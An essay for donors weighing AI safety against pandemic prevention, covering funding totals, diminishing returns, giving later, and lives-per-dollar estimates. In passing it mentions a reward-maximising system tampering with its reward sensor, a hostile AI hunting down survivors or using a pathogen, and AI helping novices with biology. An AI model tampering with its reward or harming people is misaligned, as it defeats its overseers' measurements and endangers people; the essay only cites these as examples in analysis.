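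Open Philanthropy (2015) put biosecurity first and made hiring a specialist its highest priority. Some measures would protect people from both natural and engineered outbreaks, so a funder could see some results long before the worst case happened. AI was in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that can damage power grids). Open Philanthropy had paused its own study of AI when it heard that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on it. Its view of AI then changed within a few weeks. An open letter that followed the conference persuaded it that many experts saw useful research to do, which made AI look more tractable. Musk then gave his $10 million, which made AI look less neglected and left Open Philanthropy unsure how crowded the field was.

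In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would become a major priority. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years people would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He could think of no other development as likely to have such a large effect so soon. He also considered the subject highly neglected. Musk, the only large private funder he knew of, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

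Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before the danger arrived that early technical work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because this objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and partly because he had learned of specific problems that researchers could start on. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that measures the reward. He still thought it would be easy to do harm in this field, since publicity about the risks could lead to distorted press coverage and premature regulation.

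AI was less neglected in 2016 than in 2014, so neglect cannot explain its rise in priority. Karnofsky had come to think useful work on it was possible, and he had rated AI more highly than Berger had from the start.

Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, says its early AI grants have "aged really well" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He has some grounds for this, since Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start, was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI called in to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But Berger is judging his own organisation's record, and being right about the danger does not show that the grants reduced it.

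### Why a problem is neglected

Supporters of SIAI told Sinick in 2010 that donors should favour risks from advanced technology because other risks got more attention. He doubted this, since every existential risk seemed to him to get very little attention. He added that people may ignore a problem "precisely because" they know nothing can be done about it. Ageing, for example, causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes study its causes, and many scientists stay away because they expect to fail.

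Carl Shulman, later a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered that it depends on why the attention varies. In his view, work on the smaller, more familiar forms of most risks also helps against their extreme forms. Governments fund research on engineered diseases because an attack could cause many casualties, and hardly anyone has human extinction in mind. People campaign against nuclear weapons because of the deaths a war would cause, and against climate change because of damage they can already observe. In 2010, almost no work of this kind addressed AI risk, apart from some early work on "machine ethics" prompted by military drones. Shulman added that researchers in AI's first decades had expected to succeed soon and had still done very little about the risks. It is very unlikely that they stayed away because they had studied the problem and found it hopeless.

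Shulman's explanation for the neglect of AI is plausible. It weakens Sinick's objection but doesn't remove it, because a problem can lack a familiar form and also be very hard.

80,000 Hours accepts Sinick's general point, since it treats neglect as a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It finds this most convincing when others neglect a problem because they do not value what is at stake. On this argument, a donor who cares ten times as much as the average person about future generations should expect to do about ten times as much good, by the donor's own standards, by working on their behalf, while a donor with average values should expect no such advantage.

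Shulman's explanation fits AI less well today. Companies lose money when their systems leak data or attack a customer, so they have reason to work on control even if nobody there thinks about extinction. Since the Hugging Face attack, governments have also had a familiar form of the danger to respond to. A fundraiser who still calls AI safety neglected should therefore say which part of it will stay neglected despite commercial and political pressure, and why.

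### The money on each side

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, maintains a list of funders called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). As of 1 November 2026, its entries total about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. GiveWell (2014) reported that the American government spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity in 2012, while Berger put it at about $5 billion.

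| Problem | Whose money | Amount | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Private funders | About $570 million | 2025 | Manifund |
| AI safety | Private funders | About $1.85 billion expected | 2026 | Manifund |
| Pandemics and biological attacks | US government | $5–6 billion | 2012 | Berger; GiveWell |
| Pandemics and biological attacks | Private funders | Under $10 million | 2014 | Berger |
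| Nuclear weapons | Private funders | Tens of millions | 2014 | Berger |
| Antibiotic resistance | Private funders | Under $10 million | 2014 | Berger |

Only the AI rows are current. The others record what Open Philanthropy knew when it chose its causes, and much has changed since, partly because of COVID-19. In 2020, drug companies pledged nearly $1 billion to a fund for new antibiotics. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expects to direct $100 million or more in 2026, over ten times what Berger thought all private funders were giving in 2014.

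Comparing totals from different years can make either field look far more crowded than the other. If a pandemic charity compares the AI total for 2026 with its own field's total for 2014, AI looks at least 185 times as crowded. An AI charity could do the reverse by comparing a recent pandemic total with the figure in 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, an early profile that put funding for research on superintelligence at "well under $10 million a year".

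The comparison also depends on whether the totals include government spending. AI safety probably no longer looks neglected beside biosecurity if only private money is counted, but biosecurity already had billions of dollars in 2012 if public money is included. Berger treated private and public money separately because foundations can do things that governments cannot, such as pressing for a better use of public funds. That is a reason to look at totals both with and without public money, and donors have reason to be suspicious of an appeal that gives only the convenient one.

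The AI totals are rough because some funders give to others, so some money appears in two rows. For example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which have separate rows. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the general picture.

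Coefficient Giving's row is a bigger problem because its $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, including biosecurity, while its $409 million for 2025 comes from two funds concerned mainly with AI and catastrophic risk. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it has still not published a list of them. Subtracting $100 million for biosecurity from Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure and lowering the OpenAI Foundation's to $130 million would give a 2026 total of about $1.63 billion, still nearly three times the 2025 total.

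Expected money may also arrive late. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving had publicly listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds and had announced three other awards elsewhere, worth at least $240 million in total. Together these make up a little over half of the $1 billion.

### What a threefold rise does to the next dollar

80,000 Hours believes that returns to work on a problem usually diminish logarithmically, because funders take the best opportunities first. In that case, every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as increasing it from $1 billion to $2 billion.

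If *R* is total spending, the good done is *k* × ln *R*, where *k* is a constant that depends on scale and tractability. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, *k* ÷ *R*, so it is inversely proportional to total spending. A 3.3-fold rise in spending, from $566 million to $1,852 million, reduces the value of the next dollar to 31 per cent of what it was.

If doubling resources would solve 10 per cent of the problem, an extra $1 million would solve 0.025 per cent of it at the 2025 level of spending and 0.008 per cent at the 2026 level. For a 2026 gift to be as valuable as a 2025 gift, doubling the 2026 level would have to solve 33 per cent of the problem.

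The next dollar may still do the most good in AI safety. If a dollar for AI safety did five times as much good as a dollar for biosecurity in 2025, and spending on biosecurity stayed the same, it would still do about one and a half times as much in 2026. But if it did only twice as much in 2025, biosecurity would now be the better choice. A 2025 appeal that relied on AI safety being neglected therefore needs new figures, even if the danger has not changed.

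The logarithmic curve is an assumption. A new institute may achieve little until it can afford a full team, so its last grant may do more good than its first, and 80,000 Hours accepts that returns within one organisation may increase. Research also accumulates, and if progress depends on all the money ever spent, one year's jump matters less. Manifund's Trace database has recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007. Another year of $1.85 billion would raise that total by about half, and the value of the next dollar would fall by about a third instead of more than two-thirds.

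Tractability has probably improved as well. In 2016, Karnofsky worried about preparing for a technology that did not yet exist. Researchers can now test the systems they are worried about and check whether a safeguard works on them. Nobody has measured how much more a doubling of resources would now achieve, so a fundraiser can't simply assert that the improvement makes up for the field being better funded.

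AI companies' own spending complicates this further. If the danger depends on how far development runs ahead of safety work, the relevant figure is the ratio of safety spending to development spending. If companies double their development spending while safety funding grows 3.3-fold, safety funding per dollar of development rises by only 65 per cent. But the same companies also pay for some safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a pooled fund of more than £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and in October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund's table leaves out most of this money, so it understates how crowded the field is.

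Much more money may be coming. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock-market flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10 per cent a year, they would give about $37 billion annually, which Berger rounds to $40 billion and compares with four or five Gates Foundations. Most of it may go to other causes, but even 5 per cent would add $1.85 billion a year to AI safety funding. That is as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026, and it would halve the value of the next dollar again.

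### Who can spend it

Each grant needs someone to find the project, judge it and follow it up. Manifund's estimates of each funder's AI safety staff add up to about 140 people, or roughly $13 million of expected giving per person in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people in its AI resilience team, so its expected giving comes to more than $80 million per person. These figures leave out part-time evaluators, on whom some funds rely heavily.

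Some AI safety funders show signs of strain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. The head of the company that runs its process admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. By November, the foundation Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls for AI safety research, although decisions on two were due in the summer. An extra dollar given to a large fund may therefore wait for months or go to a project that nobody has examined closely. Paying for more evaluators could do more good than giving them more money to distribute.

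Organisations worth funding are also in short supply. Coefficient Giving is advertising for people to found new AI safety groups, with $200 million or more available for those that grow. It would have less need to advertise if it already had plenty of strong applicants.

Small applicants can struggle to get funded even in a year of record giving. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for its first $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5–6 million a year, largely in small grants, gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact has filled some of that gap with 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. But several of the largest funders, including the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis, accept no unsolicited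 applications for this work, so a good project may go unfunded if its founders don't know the right people.

Political work is another gap. American tax law bars an ordinary charity from supporting candidates and limits how much it can lobby. A "social welfare" organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction, and private foundations cannot fund its lobbying as easily as individuals can. If a donor's tax relief is 35 per cent, a $1,000 gift to a charity costs the same as a $650 gift to a lobbying group. The lobbying gift is then better only if each dollar does at least 1.54 times as much good. That may well be the case where large funders are absent, but Sinick's warning applies here too. Some funders avoid lobbying because the law makes it difficult, and others because they think it will fail or do harm.

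### Giving now or investing for later

If the field cannot use all its money well this year, a donor might do better to wait. The philosopher Will MacAskill made that case in 2026 in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from the research nonprofit Forethought. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. MacAskill argues that money invested before one would plausibly grow to 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets have not priced in the explosion. AI systems could then do the work of scarce researchers and grantmakers, which would remove the hiring problem that now limits organisations. He thinks donors should give most philanthropic money during the explosion rather than before it.

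In a draft, he suggested that a large donor might give away about 5 per cent of a present-day budget before the end of 2029. Some readers of the draft thought 30 to 50 per cent would be better.

The main objection to waiting is that the field's budget may grow as fast as the donor's investment, or faster. On a logarithmic curve, the value of a gift depends on its size relative to the rest of the field's spending. A gift of $10 million to a field that spends $1 billion does as much good as a gift of $100 million to a field that spends $10 billion. A donor whose investment grows tenfold therefore gains nothing by waiting if the field's budget also grows tenfold, and loses half the gift's value if the budget grows twentyfold. This worry is realistic because the largest new donors hold shares in the AI companies and will grow richer from the same boom.

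MacAskill can reply that later money will buy more, since AI labour could make a doubling of resources far more productive. That may be true, but only if people have trustworthy AI researchers while there is still time to use them. Mowshowitz rejects the plan outright. He argues that the best moment to give will have passed by the time the investment pays off, because either people will already have lost or things will be going well and money will be abundant.

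Some projects also can't be hurried. A new institute needs years to hire well, learn from its mistakes and earn the trust of officials, and a donor who waits until 2030 can't make up that time with more money. Forethought lists a similar concern among MacAskill's own doubts, which is that good philanthropy may require step-by-step learning in the real world, however much AI labour is available. Donors' values may also change while they wait. One remedy he discusses is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose.

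MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A donor with a billion dollars may struggle to find enough good projects this year, but a donor with $5,000 needs to find only one.

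## Whether safer AI would also reduce the other risks

Some AI safety organisations argue that well-designed advanced AI could help prevent every other catastrophe, while preventing pandemics does nothing to reduce the risk from AI. If they are right, a gift to AI safety also buys some protection against the other risks, and donors undervalue it when they treat AI and pandemics as separate problems, as they usually do.

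### The case for dealing with AI first

The argument depends on how powerful advanced AI would be. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) called intelligence "the foundation of human power", since it allowed a species with unimpressive teeth and claws to build tanks. He believed people who picture AI as a machine with a professor's book-learning underestimate both the good and the harm it could do.

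In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written on SIAI's behalf, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) said that an AI smarter than humans could help people eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks. They were answering Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had suggested restricting dangerous technologies worldwide. They thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because AI would offer such large benefits and give an advantage to whoever had it, so SIAI preferred to work on making AI friendly. They did not yet rank AI above the other risks.

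In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser used the point to argue for putting AI first. He wrote that if people dealt with synthetic biology and nanotechnology but never built a friendly AI, they would gain a few years or decades before the next dangerous technology arrived. He argued that a friendly AI could prevent all other existential catastrophes and might secure a good future for billions of years.

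He also thought AI was probably the first existential risk humanity would have to face. This is a claim about timing, but he mostly supported it by arguing that the risk was severe, because a hostile AI could hunt down survivors. He referred readers to a separate paper for the dates.

### Surviving until the AI arrives

Sinick had already answered a version of this argument in 2010. He agreed that a friendly AI would be very welcome, and that its help with other risks would favour AI work if all else were equal. But he replied that human-level AI might be so far off that humanity would have to deal with the other dangers without it.

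Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on LessWrong, did not expect self-improving AI soon either, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He was certain that somebody would build it eventually unless civilisation ended first. He argued that if people had not learned by then how to give it the right values, they would lose everything they had protected from the other risks. He thought luck might get humanity through those risks even if nobody worked on them, but not through AI. The theory might easily take 100 years to work out, so he thought it was urgent to start even if the AI was 100 years away.

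Sinick saw some merit in this argument. But research on friendly AI uses money and effort that could prevent nearer disasters, and he believed this drawback outweighed the benefits. Nesov believed the benefits were greater. They disagreed about quantities, and a simple example shows which ones matter.

### An example with two risks

Suppose the arrival of advanced AI carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying humanity. Until then, all other risks together have a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year. If humanity survives the arrival, the AI removes every other risk. When AI arrives in *T* years, the chance of survival is:

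0.9 × 0.999^*T*

Halving the AI risk changes 0.9 to 0.95, and halving the other risks changes 0.999 to 0.9995.

| AI arrives in | Chance of survival | Gain from halving the AI risk | Gain from halving the other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 88.2% | 4.9 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| 200 years | 73.7% | 4.1 percentage points | 7.8 percentage points |

Muehlhauser's ranking holds if AI arrives soon, because the other risks then have little time to do harm. The two gains are equal if AI arrives in about 108 years, and Sinick's ranking holds if it takes longer, such as 200 years.

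The 0.1 per cent is invented, but it is close to what some people in the field believe. Ord's estimates of 1 in 6 for total risk and 1 in 10 for AI imply that the other risks total about 0.08 per cent a year, if the risks are independent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried group and the sceptics were about 400 years apart on when AI would become the main force shaping the future. If the sceptics' date of 2450 is right, halving the other risks would do about four times as much good as halving the AI risk.

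Many of those sceptics expected powerful AI to exist long before 2450. For this argument, though, AI arrives only when it can prevent other catastrophes. A fundraiser who cites a forecast that AI will soon be able to do office work has not shown that this date is near.

The cost of halving each risk matters as much as when AI arrives. If AI is 20 years away, halving its risk is better unless it costs more than about 5.5 times as much as halving the others. If AI is 200 years away, halving the others is better unless that costs more than 1.9 times as much as halving AI risk. One commenter on *Against "AI risk"* argued that biological risks already get far more money, and that small outbreaks prompt people to prepare for worse ones. Both points suggest that the cheapest ways to reduce biological risk are already being used. But people also learn from real outbreaks which defences work, and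 AI researchers have had much less practice of this kind. Private funding for AI safety has also grown quickly, so the cheapest ways to reduce AI risk may already be funded too.

The example also shows that Nesov's argument needs a starting risk from AI far above 10 per cent. He expected AI to go badly almost without fail if nobody prepared. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent, and work on AI safety halves it to 45. Even if AI is 200 years away, that adds about 37 percentage points to the chance of survival. Halving the other risks adds only 0.9, because most of the people it saves then die when AI arrives. So someone who is nearly sure that unprepared humanity would fail has good reason to work on AI safety almost regardless of when AI will arrive, while someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent needs to know the date to decide.

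### What a pause would cost

If AI could end the other risks, it would be more useful the sooner it came. One of the LessWrong users whom Sinick was answering made this point, and wanted resources to go to developing intelligent machines so that humanity could leave its vulnerable position as soon as possible. Another commenter objected to slowing AI research for the sake of pen-and-paper theory, because he thought the world was too unstable to wait.

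The asymmetry argument therefore also gives a reason against campaigning to stop AI development. In the example, a halt that delays AI from year 20 to year 70 exposes humanity to the other risks for 50 more years and lowers its chance of survival by about 4.3 percentage points. The halt would still be worthwhile if people used the time to cut the AI risk from 10 per cent to below 5.4 per cent. A five-year pause would only have to cut it to about 9.5 per cent.

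These drawbacks are small for anyone who thinks alignment researchers would use the delay well. But MIRI and PauseAI cannot promise donors the benefits of friendly AI without admitting that their policy would postpone those benefits. An organisation that expects a very long halt should also care more about pandemics and nuclear war than one that expects safe AI within 20 years.

### Whether AI would end the other risks

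The example assumes that AI removes all other danger. If the other risks instead continue at 0.1 per cent a year even after safe AI arrives in year 20, halving the AI risk raises the chance of survival to year 200 by 4.1 percentage points, while permanently halving the other risks raises it by 7.8. The figures are the same if AI arrives in year 200, because the timing of the AI risk within the 200 years doesn't affect the total chance of survival.

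However, if a programme halves the other risks for only the first 20 years, it adds just 0.7 points by year 200, and AI work is again the better option. A donor who doubts that AI will end the other dangers should therefore prefer lasting protection, such as better ventilation standards for buildings, to a stockpile that expires.

*Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, a post on the EA Forum, explains why so much depends on this assumption. If the risk of extinction stays high in every century, preventing one catastrophe gains less, since another may soon follow. Prevention is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a fairly short period of high risk followed by a much safer age. By Muehlhauser's argument, a friendly AI could end such a period.

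He did not explain in his reply how the AI would do this, and the other risks would need very different kinds of help. An AI could reduce deaths from disease by designing vaccines and antibiotics, much as scientists do now, and people could decide whether to use them. Similar help might produce substitutes for scarce metals. Nuclear war would be harder to prevent, because governments already know how to avoid one and better research would not make them do so. To guarantee peace, an AI would need some power over every government with nuclear weapons, or very good defences against missiles.

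An AI with that much power is close to what people fear. An AI that only gives advice is less frightening, but it would leave much of the nuclear risk in place. A fundraiser who promises that friendly AI would prevent "every other catastrophe" is therefore assuming either a very powerful system or unusually cooperative governments, and should tell donors which one.

The other half of the argument, that work on pandemics or war does nothing about AI, is also overstated. Sinick suggested in 2010 that promoting peace between countries might be the best way to make AI friendlier, because a desperate government might rush out an unsafe system during a war. Protection against disease helps too, because an AI trying to kill large numbers of people, or a person using one, might choose a pathogen, and clean indoor air and good masks would make that plan less likely to work. These measures would do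 nothing against an AI that used other means, so they would probably reduce AI risk less than they reduce pandemic risk.

### How AI could make pandemics more likely

AI might also make the pandemic risk worse long before it could remove it, by giving untrained people some of the skills needed to cause an outbreak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this worry with 153 novices in a laboratory. Among those who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2 per cent completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

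Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of novices would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help. But only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, four with AI and five without, so the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about newer models or about users who already have training.

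Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI put GPT-5 in its "High" category for biological capability that August. Both companies called their decisions precautionary. Participants in the trial had access to both models, though to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

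The trial and the safeguards are consistent. Wrongly releasing a dangerous model could contribute to a pandemic, while wrongly restricting a safe one inconveniences some biologists, so it makes sense for companies to act before the evidence is in. But a precautionary label means that the company could not rule out a danger, so a fundraiser who cites one as proof that AI can already help amateurs make a weapon has misread it.

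The same technology may also improve defence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI pays for selected developers and governments to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, to build early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that societies will need such tools to improve their preparedness faster than AI increases the risk. This is a more modest version of the promise SIAI made in 2010, and it doesn't require superintelligence. But the benefit comes from making AI more capable, which companies are doing anyway, so an AI safety charity can claim credit only for the part its own work made possible.

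If AI does raise the risk of pandemics, how far AI ranks above them depends partly on which category the added risk is counted in, even though the total risk is the same. Ord's figures are 3.3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 10 per cent for AI. Suppose AI adds half as much again to the pandemic figure, or about 1.7 percentage points. AI is then twice as dangerous as engineered pandemics if a fundraiser counts the addition as pandemic risk, and 3.5 times as dangerous if the fundraiser counts it as AI risk.

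### Biodefence as AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as one part of a larger task. His view differs considerably from the idea that if people make AI safe, they can rely on it to deal with the other risks.

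Zaremba justifies the foundation's pandemic work by pointing to AI's effect on biology. Since people could misuse AI to create many different biological threats, the foundation will favour defences that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Those defences work just as well against natural outbreaks, so OpenAI describes the foundation's biosecurity work as covering both these and outbreaks that AI makes possible. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*, which raises money for a safe transition to advanced AI, also lists defence against AI-enabled pandemics among its five areas, alongside alignment science.

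Such programmes suit donors who cannot decide between the two causes. If an air filter that removes viruses is worth its price because of natural influenza alone, a donor can buy it without deciding how dangerous AI is, and the possibility of an AI-assisted attack is a further reason to buy it. If the filter is worth its price only because of AI, the donor needs to believe that AI will increase the number of attacks, and the 2026 trial does not settle that.

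They also make it harder to tell how much money each cause receives. Manifund counts all of the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million as AI safety funding. The foundation appointed a head of bio-resilience in July, but outsiders can't tell how much goes to biodefence without a list of its grants. If a third did, about $83 million of "AI safety" money would be going to pandemic prevention, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expects to direct this year. AI safety would then have less funding than it appears to, and biosecurity would be less neglected. A donor who wants to pay for alignment research should ask any fund of this kind how much of its money went to alignment last year before giving.

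## Calculating lives saved per dollar

Many donors compare AI safety with other causes, such as malaria nets, by estimating lives saved per dollar. For an extinction risk, this is the amount by which a dollar lowers the chance of extinction, multiplied by the number of people who would die. The number of people is easy to estimate if the donor counts only those alive now. Most disputes about these calculations are about how much a dollar lowers the chance of extinction, which is very hard to estimate.

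### Salamon's estimate

Anna Salamon, then a researcher at SIAI, gave the closing talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference. She wanted people to write down rough estimates before choosing what to work on, and used AI as her example. The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter found the exercise silly, reported that she put the risk from AI at 7 per cent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. Multiplying these gives 490 million expected deaths.

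She then divided the benefit of working on the problem by its cost. According to a transcript quoted in comments on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), she said, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." She estimated that half a day of somebody's time would save about as many.

Neither source explains how she estimated the effect of a dollar, but the other figures imply it:

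- 800 lives ÷ $100 = 8 lives per dollar.
- 8 lives ÷ 7 billion people = a cut in extinction risk of about 1.1 in a billion per dollar.
- 1.1 in a billion × $500,000, roughly SIAI's budget for the year = a cut of about 1 in 1,750.

Some readers found the last figure believable. One calculated that doubling SIAI's budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction, and thought this was not obviously crazy. Eight lives per dollar sounds absurd, but it is the same claim as a 1 in 1,750 chance, which sounds merely optimistic.

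A cut of 1 in 1,750 is about 0.8 per cent of the 7 per cent risk. If every later dollar had worked as well as the first, about $61 million would have eliminated the risk. Funders have since given AI safety far more than that, and hardly anyone in the field thinks the risk is gone. This shows that Salamon's figure could never have held for long. It doesn't refute her estimate, because she was estimating the effect of the next $100 in 2009, when almost nobody was working on the problem, and later donations usually achieve less.

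Another commenter doubted that even unlimited funding could reduce total existential risk by more than about one percentage point. If he was right, then at Salamon's rate SIAI would have achieved the largest possible reduction after spending $8.75 million, less than 18 years of its budget.

### The dispute over the figure

SIAI's 2011 appeal offered to match gifts up to a total of $125,000 and quoted Peter Thiel, who called SIAI "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". The appeal did not use Salamon's number, but readers brought it up in the comments. One wrote that a rough calculation that produces a figure like that is probably wrong. Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities, said he would give his money to SIAI if the claim was true.

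In 2013 Alexander Kruel, a critic of the institute, published a list of numbers that included "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", and attributed that figure to Salamon. Muehlhauser objected that Kruel had left out Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. Others added that she had been estimating the value of making advanced AI go well, a wider aim than funding one institute.

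Kruel's defenders pointed out that a slide had displayed the figure while Salamon spoke, so it was not a casual aside. She had also said that the bargain "seems robust", and that the estimate would fall by perhaps a factor of ten if AI arrived more slowly. Muehlhauser disagreed with that part of the talk, and Salamon then agreed with him. She said that the question now seemed more complicated to her than in 2009, that her estimate was lower though still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

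Kruel's division was correct, but he presented his own wording as hers. His reading was still natural, since she ended by asking people to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute, according to The New Atlantis. Audiences tend to remember a number and forget the warning that came with it, so fundraisers should probably not put a figure on a slide if they would not defend it without that warning.

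Some published estimates for health charities have also been too favourable. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life, and GiveWell expected VillageReach, a charity that delivers medical supplies, to save lives for under $1,000 each. Both figures were several times too low. People found those errors within a few years because they could check the costs and the number of children who died, but nobody has been able to check Salamon's estimate in the same way.

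### How wrong the estimate could be

A donor who doubts an estimate can ask how wrong it would have to be to change their decision. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, lists four health programmes that save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. One of them, cash incentives for childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria, costs $4,500 per life saved. At Salamon's rate, $4,500 given to AI safety saves 36,000 lives. Her estimate could be 36,000 times too high and AI safety would still save as many lives per dollar as the vaccination programme, even if the donor counts only people alive today. For the other three programmes, the factor ranges from 28,000 to 44,000.

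The weakest input is the share of AI risk that a given sum of money removes. The table shows results for different values of this share, first assuming Salamon's 7 per cent risk and then the 0.38 per cent that superforecasters gave in 2022.

| Share of the AI risk that $500,000 removes | Cost per life at 7% risk | Cost per life at 0.38% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 122 (implied by Salamon) | $0.13 | $2.30 |
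| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $190 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1,020 | $18,800 |
| 1 in 4.4 million | $4,500 | $82,900 |

Lowering the risk estimate from 7 per cent to 0.38 per cent makes each life about 18 times as expensive to save. Replacing the top row's figure for the share of risk removed with the bottom row's makes it about 36,000 times as expensive. The cost of saving a life therefore depends far more on how much of the risk the organisation can remove than on the probability of catastrophe, which fundraisers spend most of their effort defending.

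*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* tries to estimate directly how much risk a dollar removes when it is spent on research papers. It supposes that 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade some fraction *R* of AI researchers to take safety seriously. If *A* is the chance that somebody builds such an AI and *C* is the cost of one paper, the natural formula for the risk removed per dollar is *A* × *R* ÷ (100 × *C*). With invented values of 50 per cent, 10 per cent and $50,000, the result is 1 in 100 million, or about 70 lives per dollar, nearly nine times Salamon's figure. A donor can at least check the cost of a paper, but a sceptic would reject the formula's assumption that persuading a tenth of researchers removes a tenth of the danger.

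The health figure has much better evidence behind it. GiveWell published its calculation for a 2020 grant for malaria nets in Guinea, where $4,500 paid for 1,001 nets. People used about 795 of them, which protected 1,431 people. About 12 of those people would have died in a year without nets, and trials suggest the nets reduce this to 11.4. Over the 2.1 years a net lasts, that saves about 1.3 lives. GiveWell then lowers the figure to 1.0 because its grant leads other funders to move money elsewhere. Researchers can investigate each step, and an error in one would probably change the result by a factor of two or three.

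The break-even test does not cover the possibility that a gift does harm. If work on AI safety speeds up dangerous AI, the gift causes deaths, and even a margin of 36,000 cannot make up for that. A fair chance of harm is enough to cancel much of the expected benefit. If a project has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is only a tenth of that amount.

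The lives-per-dollar test also cannot rank AI against similar risks. Suppose a biosecurity charity spends $500,000 to remove 0.8 per cent of a 1 per cent risk of extinction from engineered pathogens. It saves more than one life per dollar, and would still match the vaccination programme if that estimate were about 5,000 times too high. A fundraiser can use the test to argue that preventing extinction deserves money, but a donor who already accepts that and is choosing between AI and pandemics learns very little from it.

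### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky opposed this whole way of choosing a charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses, admit that the answer is very uncertain, and act on it anyway because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. Such donors give a wild guess the same weight as a careful measurement. They would have to let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if they could instead spend $1,000 on medical research that might, at a guess, save two people.

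He also thought that if donors gave to whichever charity had the highest estimate, charities would do best to choose a promising-sounding programme and publish nothing that might lower its estimate. Donors would also have little reason to fund a sceptical investigation of the top-ranked cause, even though a mistake there would waste the most money.

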